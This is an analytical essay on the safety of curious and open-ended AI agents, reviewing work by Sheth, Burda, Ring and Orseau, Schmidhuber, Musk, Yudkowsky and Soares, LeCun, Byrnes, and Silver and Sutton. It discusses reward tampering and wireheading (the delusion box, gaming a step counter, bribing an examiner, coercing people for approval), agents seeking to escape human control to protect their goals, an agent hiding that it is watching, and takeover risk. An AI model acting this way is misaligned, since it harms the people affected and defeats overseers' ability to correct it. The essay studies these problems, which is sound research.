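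The derivation has a small gap because it moves from average loss to average probability. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.5 to the artifact that appears first, which is a loss of 1 bit. For a later artifact, there is an 80% chance that the system produces something the model gave a probability of 0.9, and a 20% chance that it produces something the model gave 1 in 1,024. The average loss rises to about 2.1 bits, but the average probability also rises, to 0.72. This doesn't weaken the argument much, since the novelty condition already includes predictions getting worse.

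The next part of the argument is about safety checks. Let $h(A)$ be the harm an artifact causes. The risk that an observer estimates at time $t$ is

$$R_t(A_T) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_T) \mid M_t]$$

and an artifact passes the check if this risk is no greater than some threshold $\epsilon$. Sheth and colleagues say that certification fails when one artifact passes and a later one exceeds the threshold. A household robot might pass every test while it can only push objects around, then learn to turn on the stove. The tests weren't wrong, but they covered a robot with fewer skills.

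As written, their formula uses the estimate from time $t$ for both artifacts. It therefore describes an inspector who can already tell that the later artifact is too risky. The more worrying case is one in which the inspector's estimate is low and the actual harm turns out to be high:

$$R_t(A_T) \le \epsilon < h(A_T)$$

Sheth and colleagues also define a similar failure for alignment with human values. They concede that this failure doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it needs a separate account of those values. Harm doesn't follow from these two conditions either, since a system whose artifacts are all harmless can satisfy both and pass every check.

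Unpredictability also makes failures harder to investigate. Small early differences can lead to large ones later, so investigators may be unable to reproduce the steps that led to a harmful result. When several agents and tools interact, the combination may do damage even if each behaves acceptably on its own. Sheth and colleagues support these concerns with reports of incidents involving deployed agents, though they say that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use.

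### Hard to predict is not the same as harmful

Hughes and colleagues count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended. Human experts couldn't foresee its moves, but they could be fairly sure that it would win, and all it could do was place stones on a board. Predicting exactly what a system will do is a different problem from predicting the outcome, and safety depends mostly on the outcome.

AlphaGo had a fixed reward, yet it meets the definition of open-ended AI that Sheth and colleagues use. This also weakens their claim that ordinary reinforcement learning is easier to predict because its fixed reward makes some behaviour more likely, whereas open-ended AI has no such stabilising objective. A curious agent has a fixed reward too, so we can predict in general terms that it will go where its world model is inaccurate.

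The definition also leaves open how well people can predict a system if they keep watching it. Suppose the loss is simply the number of artifacts that have appeared since the observer last looked, so that $L_t(T) = T - t$. Both conditions hold, and the losses look like this:

| Observer last looked at | Loss on artifact 11 | Loss on artifact 20 | Loss on artifact 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact 10 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
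| Artifact 19 | | 1 | 31 |
| Artifact 49 | | | 1 |

Predictions get steadily worse the further ahead they reach, but the next artifact is always equally easy to predict. Someone who checked every artifact would predict the fiftieth as well as the eleventh. If they checked only every 20 artifacts, the loss would climb to 20 before the next check.

In some other systems that meet the definition, the loss on the next artifact keeps growing even with constant checking. If $L_t(T) = T(T - t)$, for example, that loss is 11 for the eleventh artifact and 50 for the fiftieth. Researchers would therefore have to measure, for each system, whether regular checks are enough. Sheth and colleagues propose, among other measures, a budget that limits how much each artifact may differ from the last, which might keep a system closer to the first case.

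Sheth and colleagues claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. One reason to worry about speed is that a faster system produces more artifacts between checks. But they don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, and a Go program can find new strategies faster without endangering anyone. The trade-off is more plausible for a system that can act on the world. They allow for this difference by accepting weaker safety guarantees in art and games than in science or robotics.

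Real systems also run out of novelty. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training. They expect novelty to last longer with richer environments and larger agents.

The opposite problem arises when a system's output becomes too complex for people to follow. The output would no longer be learnable to them, so the system would no longer count as open-ended under the definition, but it would be harder to oversee. An argument that covers only open-ended systems therefore leaves out some of the most dangerous ones.

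If we can't predict what an agent will do, we can't rule out harm, and this matters more the longer the agent keeps learning. Suppose each new skill has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 10% after 100 skills and 63% after 1,000. For a program that can only act on a Go board, the chance per skill is close to zero, so learning more strategies adds almost no risk. The danger depends on what the agent can affect, how harmful its mistakes could be and whether people notice them in time.

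A robot that has unexpectedly learned to turn on the stove may have no reason to resist when its owner switches it off, unlike the agents that the power-seeking argument predicts. If the unpredictability view is right and the power-seeking view is wrong, ordinary means of correction would be much more useful, provided someone uses them before the harm is done.

Sheth and colleagues also respond to some researchers' view that groups of open-ended agents may learn to cooperate without anyone imposing it. They argue that coordination in controlled experiments may not carry over to long-running systems with few constraints, where group behaviour can also amplify failures. That is a good reason not to rely on spontaneous cooperation, but it doesn't show that cooperation will fail.

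Another objection is that open-ended search can improve safety by finding varied ways to attack and test other models. Sheth and colleagues recommend this use but warn that the same inventiveness can produce failures that existing tests don't cover. Sceptics also doubt that anyone can constrain open-ended systems without making them useless, and some fear that too much caution will delay valuable applications. Sheth and colleagues answer that finding risks early preserves the benefits and helps avoid excessive regulation later. This addresses the fear of delay but doesn't show that the constraints would work.

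### What curious agents did in games

Experiments with curious agents give some idea of how well people can predict such an agent's behavior from its reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. Each agent's only reward was its error in predicting what would happen next. The agents received no points and no signal that a game had ended.

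In most games, the agents learned to score anyway, and one version outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents could do worse than random play. In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, removing bricks creates more complicated patterns, so the agent earned points as a by-product of seeking them. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity leads to high scores because game designers place new things along the path to success. Nobody arranges a kitchen so that the interesting things are where a robot ought to go, so the good results may not carry over to a robot working there.

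The agents also learned to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it brought little reward. They were avoiding predictable scenes, although the behaviour looks like self-preservation. If the start of the game had been hard to predict, the same reward could have favoured dying.

When curious agents controlled both paddles in the tennis-like game Pong, their rallies grew longer until they reached a limit of the software running the game, which began flashing random colours and stopped responding to the agents. The reward did not refer to the software, and the failure was a side effect of playing for so long.

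Burda and colleagues saw no sign of the noisy TV problem in these games, so they built a test for it. They put a television in a nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Unlike the agents in the main study, this one also received a reward for reaching a goal. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning but didn't always trap it for good, since in some runs the agent eventually reached the goal consistently. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* recounts this remote-control demonstration.

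The problem did appear in an ordinary game later that year. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, studied Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and few rewards. They gave some agents a curiosity reward in addition to the game score. One that was curious about the effects of its actions ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, so the agent could never tell which room it would be in next when it was near a doorway. Its mean score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward.

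The same paper tested a different reward, the error in predicting the output of a fixed network whose input is the current screen. That network always gives the same output for the same screen, so random events don't keep the error high once the screens are familiar. An agent with this reward did far better, averaging 8,152 points. But once it had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often kept returning to dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges.

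Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous situations are rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. This fits the earlier finding that curious agents avoid death. An agent that prefers unfamiliar situations may seek out danger but avoid dying, because death returns it to a familiar starting point. Someone who knew the reward could have predicted that the agent would prefer unfamiliar things, but probably not that it would dance around a skull.

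Game agents also get a new life after every mistake. A household robot with the same habit might hover around a hot stove, and a kitchen fire can't be undone. More recent work on curiosity, such as Bhaskara and Wang's 2026 grid experiments, has tested how well agents learn to predict a noisy world, not whether they pick up dangerous habits.

### Accepting some misalignment

Nobody can guarantee that everything an agent learns will be acceptable if some of it can't be foreseen. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that learning robots, at least, cannot be fully aligned with human values. One approach is to build machines that make genuine moral choices, but this might require something like consciousness, and the machines could choose values other than human ones. The alternative is to teach robots a set of values, but people disagree about who should select the values and which to include, values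 change over time, and programmers may be unable to capture all the exceptions.

These difficulties show that no robot can satisfy everyone, but not that every robot must sometimes do something terrible. People who disagree about a great deal still agree that a robot shouldn't burn down the house. Van Lier and colleagues separately point out that a robot can be very closely aligned overall and still learn one unacceptable behaviour.

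They therefore set three conditions for accepting the remaining risk. The risk must be limited, taking into account how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed, whether the damage is reversible and whether small risks could add up. It must be justified to those who bear it, because a company might accept a risk that falls entirely on its workers. And the judgement must stay open to revision because conditions change, as when hotter summers cause playground equipment that was once safe to burn children.

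To meet these conditions, van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in four stages:

1. Developers test the robot's reliability and make its appearance match its abilities. For example, they might remove eyes that can't see.
2. Experts on a particular setting list what could go wrong there. They can approve the robot, reject it or send it back for changes.
3. The robot learns on the job in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where several people supervise it. They phase out unwanted behaviour and draw up an "authorized envelope" of things it may learn.
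4. Private owners can use the robot within that envelope. Some robots might require a licence, and a response team could remove one that malfunctions.

The plan relies on knowing roughly what a robot can do. Van Lier and colleagues compare robots to animals, which people can live with even though they can't predict their every move. A dog's body, training and surroundings limit what it might do, so people can put up a fence or keep it on a lead.

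In the second stage, they ask the experts to judge how likely and severe each incident would be, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that designers face unknowns whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Starting in a restricted setting helps because people can learn from small failures before allowing the robot to do more, but not if the first serious failure is a disaster or the robot learns something dangerous only after it has left the supervised setting.

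Some harms may be too severe for any such process to make acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues agree that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, and say developers shouldn't deploy a robot whose risk they can't credibly limit. Applied strictly, this rule would bar any agent whose worst possible behaviour is unknown. A small robot with one gripper might pass, because its body limits the damage it can do. A software agent with internet access has no comparable limit. Van Lier and colleagues leave open how their framework would apply to systems based on language models.

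Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means agents that can make productive use of almost any situation in their environment. He thinks the most we can achieve is "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He argues that the abilities that make an agent useful also make it less safe. A robot in a nursing home needs creativity, goals of its own and the ability to keep learning, or it will fail whenever something unexpected happens. But these abilities would also let it deceive or disobey people, and continued learning could erase the good behaviour it had when it left the factory.

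Minai proposes three principles for designing such agents:

- Agents and people should be able to understand each other's minds, which he thinks would be easier if the agents worked more like animals.
- Agents should have built-in features that limit misalignment or expose it before it becomes dangerous.
- Agents should learn ethics from the beginning of their training, in stages that match their growing abilities.

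He compares current methods, which train a capable model first and correct its behaviour afterwards, to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves. Children learn not to throw tantrums long before they are as strong as adults, and he hopes that early training will make an agent's values as hard to remove as those childhood lessons. He accepts that even these values could fail under stress or bad influence, as people's values do.

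Van Lier and colleagues want people to be able to shut a robot down or return it to a safe state, but Minai expects kill switches to be futile and counterproductive. He also doubts that our experience with animals will transfer easily to artificial agents. We can guess why a bird flies away because we also flee from danger, but an artificial agent could have entirely unfamiliar needs and motives.

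"Almost always acceptable" is also a weak standard when there are many agents, and Minai imagines millions or even billions of them. If a million agents each made 1,000 decisions a day and only one decision in a million was unacceptable, they would still make 1,000 unacceptable decisions every day. The definition doesn't distinguish a rude remark from a lethal accident, so it would need a separate limit on severity to rule out rare disasters.

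Minai concludes that we must either live with the risk or hope that true AGI never arrives. People who consider the worst outcomes unacceptable could also decide not to build such agents.

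## The view that curious machines would spare or protect people

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the first curiosity rewards, expects curious machines to study people rather than fight them. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has argued since at least 2023 that a very curious AI would be the safest kind. On this view, curiosity itself protects people, so safety doesn't depend on an off switch or a list of rules.

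The view can involve three separate claims: that a curious machine would find people interesting, that it would keep them alive, and that it would respect their wishes. Someone could accept the first and reject the other two, since a collector who finds beetles fascinating may still kill them and pin them to a board.

### Schmidhuber's argument from compression

In Schmidhuber's theory, an agent keeps a record of everything it observes and tries to store that record in as few bits as possible. Any regularity it discovers lets it shorten the record. The reward is compression progress, the number of bits the agent saves by improving its compressor:

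$$r_t = L_{\text{old}}(h_t) - L_{\text{new}}(h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the record so far, and $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are its compressed lengths before and after the agent's latest learning step, which improved the compressor.

Suppose a robot needs 700,000 bits to store its films of falling apples. It then works out that all the apples accelerate at the same rate, and with this rule it needs only 400,000 bits, so it earns a reward of 300,000. Further films of apples earn it almost nothing because it already has the rule. The reward closely resembles learning progress but is measured in bits instead of prediction error, so static also earns the robot nothing. A black screen earns it nothing because it was easy to compress from the start.

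People matter to the argument because they are full of patterns a machine would not yet have found. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who reject the argument, summarise it in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, Schmidhuber links science and art to simplicity, because a good theory explains many observations briefly and a symmetrical face takes only half as long to describe. Since people produce science and art, an AI that looked for simple explanations would see them as interesting and useful allies.

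Schmidhuber himself expects this interest to fade. In a 2017 interview with The Hindu, *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he says that AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilisation. He expects them later to care more about other AIs and move into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth. On this view, curiosity would protect people only for a time, and afterwards people's safety would depend on the machines' indifference.

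He defends that indifference in *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG. He says most beings, including politicians and frogs, pay attention mainly to those like themselves, because they share goals with them and can cooperate or compete. Superintelligent AIs, he argues, would likewise be interested in one another and would have no more reason to kill people than people have to kill ants, which are still plentiful.

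Ants have survived as a group, but builders pour concrete over their nests without any ill will. Schmidhuber concedes to The Hindu that people have accidentally exterminated many species. He also assumes that conflict comes from shared goals, but Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals can need the same resources. Plentiful sunlight in space would ease the competition, but machines built on Earth would start with nearby resources.

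In the interview with The Hindu, Schmidhuber also compares teaching ethics to an AI with raising children, whom we allow to explore but punish if they burn ants with a lens. The example is awkward for this view because the children's curiosity endangers the ants and an adult has to protect them.

He concedes more in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview, where he quotes one of his own papers as saying that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed". He argues that once someone publishes a practical recipe for self-improving AI, users will give their systems many different goals, often partly in conflict with human goals. The laws of physics and the available resources will then determine which systems multiply, he says, and the survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good. So even if every curious machine left people alone,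 machines with other goals might not. A machine that used its resources to study people could also lose out to one that used them to copy itself.

### Musk's version

In a talk on Twitter in July 2023, Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and that the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably less interesting than people.

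Musk gave a fuller version of this argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, which in his view requires an AI to be curious and to exist. He infers that such an AI would want intelligence to spread and last, and would want to see what becomes of humanity. If it wiped people out, he argues, it would gain a tiny number of additional robots, all identical, and lose the information about how humanity might have developed.

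Comparing people with identical robots makes it easy to conclude that people are more interesting. Patel objected that an AI could turn people's matter into something more interesting than people, and that it could make a million different kinds of robot. A commenter in the online discussion *Some quotes & few personal opinions* similarly suggests that a curious AI might cover the Earth with its own kind and marvel at the society that emerged. Musk's point that an AI would give up little by leaving people alone still has some force if the AI has the resources of a whole solar system. It has less force early on, when most of what the AI could use is on Earth.

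Patel also doubted that truth-seeking leads to good values, since Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries while serving their governments. Musk replied that scientists trapped in such a system will do physics within it. That may explain their conduct, but it doesn't answer Patel's point that someone can be rigorous about physics and still serve terrible ends.

Musk also does not describe a system that learns from a curiosity reward. He expects future training to test an AI's designs against the laws of physics, which would reward designs that work. He plans to tell Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remember to expand human consciousness. This adds a human-centred value, which he would need less if curiosity were enough. He says that "these things are only probabilities".

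Musk's later statements rely even less on curiosity. In August 2026 he told employees that AI will inevitably become impossible to control, according to Landymore (2026) in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, a hostile article that draws on reporting by The Information. In December he suggested that humans could serve as a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). He also wanted developers to instil American values such as freedom of thought in AI. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava, in *Elon Musk*, reports that he had earlier put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20% and didn't withdraw the estimate when interviewed again.

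### The delusion box

There is a more technical reason to prefer curiosity to other drives. An agent that judges its success by what it observes could succeed by falsifying its observations. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this temptation with an imaginary device they call the delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which runs a program that the agent chooses:

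$$o_t = d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is the input from the outside world, $d_t$ is the program and $o_t$ is what the agent sees. At first the program passes everything on unchanged, but the agent could replace it with one that always shows a sunny beach.

Ring and Orseau compare four ideal agents modelled on AIXI. The agents differ only in what they maximise and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
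|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number it observes | Shows itself the highest reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, judging by its observations | Shows itself that it has reached the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Keeps looking at the outside world |

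An agent may try the box without being certain that it works. Ring and Orseau calculate that if the reinforcement-learning agent can earn an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it will switch to the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. For the goal-seeking agent, each step of delay halves the value of success. If its goal takes ten steps in the outside world and one through the box, a 1 in 512 chance that the box works is enough for it to try the box.

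The knowledge-seeking agent starts with a weighted list of possible environments and scores higher as its observations rule more of them out. If the list has 16 equally likely environments, and four of these contain a delusion box and differ only in what lies behind it, then discovering the box leaves four candidates. If the agent programs the box to show a beach, it will see a beach in all four and rule out none. If it leaves the box alone, it can find out which of the four it is in. For the other three agents, a pleasing observation is worth the same whether it comes from the world or the box.

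Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and "arguments" because they don't have complete proofs for all of them. The statement about knowledge-seeking covers an idealised agent that already knows how its environment will respond, and they only expect similar behaviour from an agent that has to learn this. They also claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently, so it might use it occasionally. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proves that an agent of this kind, which needs no teacher, explores optimally in the long run, given certain ways of weighting the future.

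The score rewards improbable observations on the assumption that the environment contains no true randomness, a weakness that the box doesn't test. In the *AIXIjs* demonstration, agents with rewards of this type stopped exploring and watched a random tile. An agent that avoids deceiving itself could therefore still spend all its time observing noise.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* favours another possible remedy besides curiosity: calculating an agent's success from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations, so that a false picture of a beach wouldn't count as a beach. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that agents with bad models have simpler problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

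Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it does what its designers intended. Their argument does not consider people. If it is right, such an agent will keep investigating the real world, which includes people. An agent using a delusion box, by contrast, might need nothing from people except to be left running.

### Simple explanations without people

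Yudkowsky and Soares agree that science and art would satisfy a drive for simple explanations better than static would. But they think a machine could satisfy that drive far better by building devices that turn a short "seed" into complicated data and then reveal the seed. Yudkowsky put this objection to Schmidhuber after a talk in 2009.

Suppose a device expands a random 128-bit seed into a billion bits of output. The agent can't guess the seed, because a computer testing a billion billion possibilities every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. To the agent, the output looks random and takes a billion bits to store. Once the device reveals the seed, the agent can replace the whole output with the seed and the generating program, which together might take 10,000 bits, saving 99.999% of the space.

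People can't easily compete with that. Someone talking at 150 words a minute produces roughly 7,200 bits of uncompressed text each minute, so they would have to talk for 96 days without a break to supply a billion bits. Video would supply them faster, but a machine that had processed a lot of video could already compress most of it.

Whether the trick earns the agent anything depends on what the reward counts:

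| What the reward counts | First device | Each later device |
|---|---|---|
| Any shortening of the record | About 1 billion bits | About 1 billion bits |
| Only shortening that comes from a better compressor | Up to about 1 billion bits | About 0 |
| Information gain, for an ideal reasoner who knows the generator | At most 128 bits | At most 128 bits |

If the agent is rewarded for any shortening, it can go on building devices forever. If it is rewarded only for improving its compressor, it may learn a general method from the first device, which is to look for a seed, run the generator and check the result. Its existing compressor can then shorten the output of each new device as soon as the seed appears, so the agent learns nothing more about compression and earns almost no reward.

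Schmidhuber's formula is meant to reward this kind of improvement, but with some compressors it would also reward memorisation. A compressor that encodes each bit before it reads the next can't use a seed that arrives at the end. A new compressor that had memorised the seed could use it from the start, and the formula would give a reward of a billion bits for memorising 128. A designer could close this loophole by counting only improvements that also help with data from other sources.

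If the reward is information gain, an ideal reasoner can learn at most the 128 bits it didn't know from each device, however long the output is. It would need about 7.8 million such devices to collect a billion bits.

The seed trick thus defeats a loosely defined drive but not a strict one. Even a strict drive doesn't guarantee an interest in people, because the agent could give itself puzzles to work out, for example by inventing games or breeding simulated creatures. Its interest in people would then depend on how much it could learn from them compared with other uses of the same resources, which nobody knows. People do have the advantage of being the product of a long history that a machine couldn't quickly repeat if it destroyed them.

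Yudkowsky and Soares think the original mistake was to consider only the solutions a kind person would choose. They cite a 1970s experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles for slow population growth. Some beetles laid fewer eggs or took longer to grow up, and others cannibalized larvae, but none learned to eat less. Selective breeding is very different from planning by a superintelligence, so the experiment doesn't show what a curious machine would do, but it does give a reason to distrust a prediction that rests mainly on how pleasant it sounds.

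### Whether the curiosity would last

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an advanced AI would stay curious. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they argue that investigating new things is useful for almost any goal, but an agent can do it without enjoying it or valuing it for its own sake. It can estimate how useful the information would be and investigate when that outweighs the effort.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it likely, though not certain, that an AI that started out with a curiosity drive would replace it with a calculation of whether investigating is worthwhile. For example, an agent might notice a discoloured patch of ground and estimate a 1% chance of finding treasure worth £500. Digging is then worth £5 on average, so the agent will dig if that costs £2 but not if it costs £10. It can also learn from experience that odd things sometimes turn out to be useful for unforeseen reasons,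 and set aside some time for them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this more efficient than human curiosity, which can lead people to waste time on useless puzzles and lose interest in useful mathematics.

An AI that studied people only to make better plans would stop once further study was no longer worth the resources. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI whose goal is the tastiest possible cheesecake. It uses up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then makes the best one for the rest of time and never gets bored.

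The argument works less well against an agent whose only goal is to learn. Such an agent would have reason to refuse to start ignoring useless facts, because it would expect to learn less. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same logic when they describe an AI that wants only titanium cubes and declines to become a happier machine because it would then make fewer of them. However, they distinguish between having an impulse and endorsing it. Training might give an AI a habit of exploring that it doesn't endorse, and it could drop that habit without a sense of loss. That seems a greater risk for a system trained mainly on other tasks, like the one Musk describes, than for Schmidhuber's ideal agent.

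### Keeping people alive and respecting their wishes

Even an AI with a lasting interest in people might not keep all of them. In the coin example, each flip taught the agent less than the one before. People are much more varied than coin flips, but the eight-billionth person would probably still teach a machine less than each of the first few thousand did. The machine might keep only a small population, or only records. Musk hopes that an AI would want to see what humanity does next. Records wouldn't satisfy that interest, but a small population might.

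Patel asked Musk about chimpanzees, whose territory people are not trying to expand. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead created protected zones for them. He described himself as "very pro-human" and said he wanted people to be along for the ride. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about human survival as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

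Chimpanzees in a reserve don't decide where its boundary runs, and scientists who found chimpanzees interesting also kept many of them in laboratories. Musk doesn't promise people more control than the chimpanzees have. He told Patel that humans won't control something vastly more intelligent than they are. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi* that he told the writer Walter Isaacson that AI will control itself.

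Curiosity can give a machine a reason to override people's wishes, because it can often learn more from experiments than from observation. Suppose an agent would learn 3 bits a day by watching a town and 8 bits a day by cutting off its water supply. If the agent were rewarded only for learning, it would get more reward by cutting off the water. Sometimes an agent would learn more by not interfering, like a biologist who watches birds from a hide because they behave differently when they notice her. The town would then keep its water, but the agent would have a reason to hide that it was watching.

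## The view that built-in drives and limits can make such agents safe

In the water example, the agent learns 5 more bits a day by cutting off the town's supply than by watching the town. If its designer gave it a penalty for causing distress that outweighed those 5 bits, it would leave the water on. Some researchers think self-directed agents can become safe in roughly this way. They accept that curiosity and a wish for control don't protect anyone by themselves, but they expect that designers can choose what else an agent wants, how much of it and on whose behalf. All their proposals leave the agent with goals, which Bengio would rather avoid.

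### A fixed list of costs

The computer scientist Yann LeCun calls his version "objective-driven AI". LeCun (2023), in slides for a talk, describes systems that learn to predict the world and then plan actions that satisfy their objectives. In the underlying design, which he published in 2022, the agent uses its world model to compare possible series of actions. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, low for pleasant states and high for painful or dangerous ones, and the agent looks for the series with the lowest total:

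$$a^{*}_{1:n} = \arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} C(\hat{s}_t)$$

Here $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ actions and $C$ is its cost.

Part of the cost is fixed and part is learned. The designer writes the agent's basic drives into the fixed part, the "intrinsic cost". A robot might have a low cost when it stands upright, has a full battery, meets something new or sees happy people nearby, and a high cost when it is close to a fire or holding a dangerous tool. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes everything the 2022 paper says about the intrinsic cost in a detailed critique (Byrnes, 2023, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*). The learned part, the critic, estimates from experience how much intrinsic cost a situation will lead to later. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, so that the agent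 can't learn to behave badly.

Suppose a robot has to carry a pan of boiling water to a table while a child is playing on the direct route. With invented figures, its choice might look like this:

| Plan | Task cost | Safety cost | Total | Total if the world model misses the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the direct route | 3 | 20 | 23 | 3 |
| Go round by the other door | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

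The robot goes round by the other door. Nobody had to program that route, because the safety penalty applies to any plan whose results the robot can predict. This is the design's main attraction. It partly answers the worry about unpredictability, since designers have to recognise bad outcomes but don't have to foresee every behaviour that could lead to them.

But if the world model misses the child, the robot takes the direct route even though its safety term works perfectly. Planning also makes rare errors matter more. Suppose the agent wrongly rates 1 in 10,000 harmful plans as acceptable. The chance that it misjudges at least one is 0.1% if it considers ten harmful plans, but over 99.99% if it considers 100,000, and the agent is searching for plans that seem unusually good. Byrnes expects this problem to be worst for an AI that can invent new technology, because many of its plans would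 be unlike anything the critic had learned from.

He also argues that several of the proposed drives, including curiosity, give the agent the usual instrumental reasons to escape human control. An agent that wants a full battery, for example, has reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. He thinks removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because an AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentive.

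LeCun has argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. His argument doesn't address Byrnes's example of an agent that has no drive to dominate and seeks control only to keep its battery charged.

The social drives are supposed to have the opposite effect. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would work. He imagines people rating frames of video from the robot's camera on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether those people are happy and praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a network to predict the ratings, then freeze it inside the cost module. The robot could then get nearly perfect scores by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they thanked it constantly. It could also make films of happy people and adjust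 the textures until the network gave them extremely high scores.

An engineer could add a question about whether the people had agreed to be there, which might deal with the beds but not with the films. The network learned from ordinary scenes, and a capable planner can produce scenes unlike any of them. Byrnes is criticising his own reconstruction, and he calls such failures likely, not certain. He also accepts that kind machines are possible in principle, since some mechanism in human brains produces kindness, but he objects that nobody knows how to write that mechanism down.

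*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* suggests changes to LeCun's architecture, here called H-JEPA, that might meet Byrnes's objections. The reply concedes that a component meant to keep the agent altruistic could fail and that the design isn't provably safe, but points out that training on human feedback isn't either. The comparison is fair, but it only shows that the alternatives have problems too.

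LeCun's paper makes the module immutable by ruling out external modification. This would protect it from tampering but, taken literally, would also stop its owners from correcting a bad term. The paper does let another component, the configurator, adjust the module to produce different behaviour at different times. If the configurator can also adjust the safety terms, those terms are not fixed.

### Rewards that users can adjust

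In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose letting an agent's reward change as people react to what it does. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years, instead of from human data. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure results. At present, human experts often judge an AI's answer before anyone has tried it. Someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe, and an agent that learns from people who eat the cakes may discover good recipes that the expert would have rejected.

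Almost anything measurable can serve as a grounded reward, including exam results, profits and carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine these signals to suit each user. In a simple version, the reward would be a weighted sum:

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, x_{i,t}$$

If a user asks the agent to improve their fitness, the signals $x_i$ might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent maximises the weighted sum of these signals, while the system adjusts the weights $w_i$ to increase the satisfaction the user reports. Silver and Sutton think this would let a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of learning and correct misalignment along the way. The reward is extrinsic because it tracks something a person wants, but an agent pursuing it for years would have to set many goals of its own.

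In a podcast, Silver defended the idea as a safety measure, using the familiar thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and covers the world with them. He argued that if the AI's overall goal were human well-being, it would notice people's distress as the paperclips piled up and change what it was optimising. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research was still needed.

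Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a capable agent could get more reward by interfering with the measurements or the people. It could force the user to exercise under threat of death, or strap the step counter to a paint shaker. An active person might take 10,000 steps a day, but a shaker that registered two steps a second would record 172,800. An agent helping someone learn Spanish over five years could copy itself, accumulate money and bribe the examiner. If the reward includes human approval, the agent could extract it by force.

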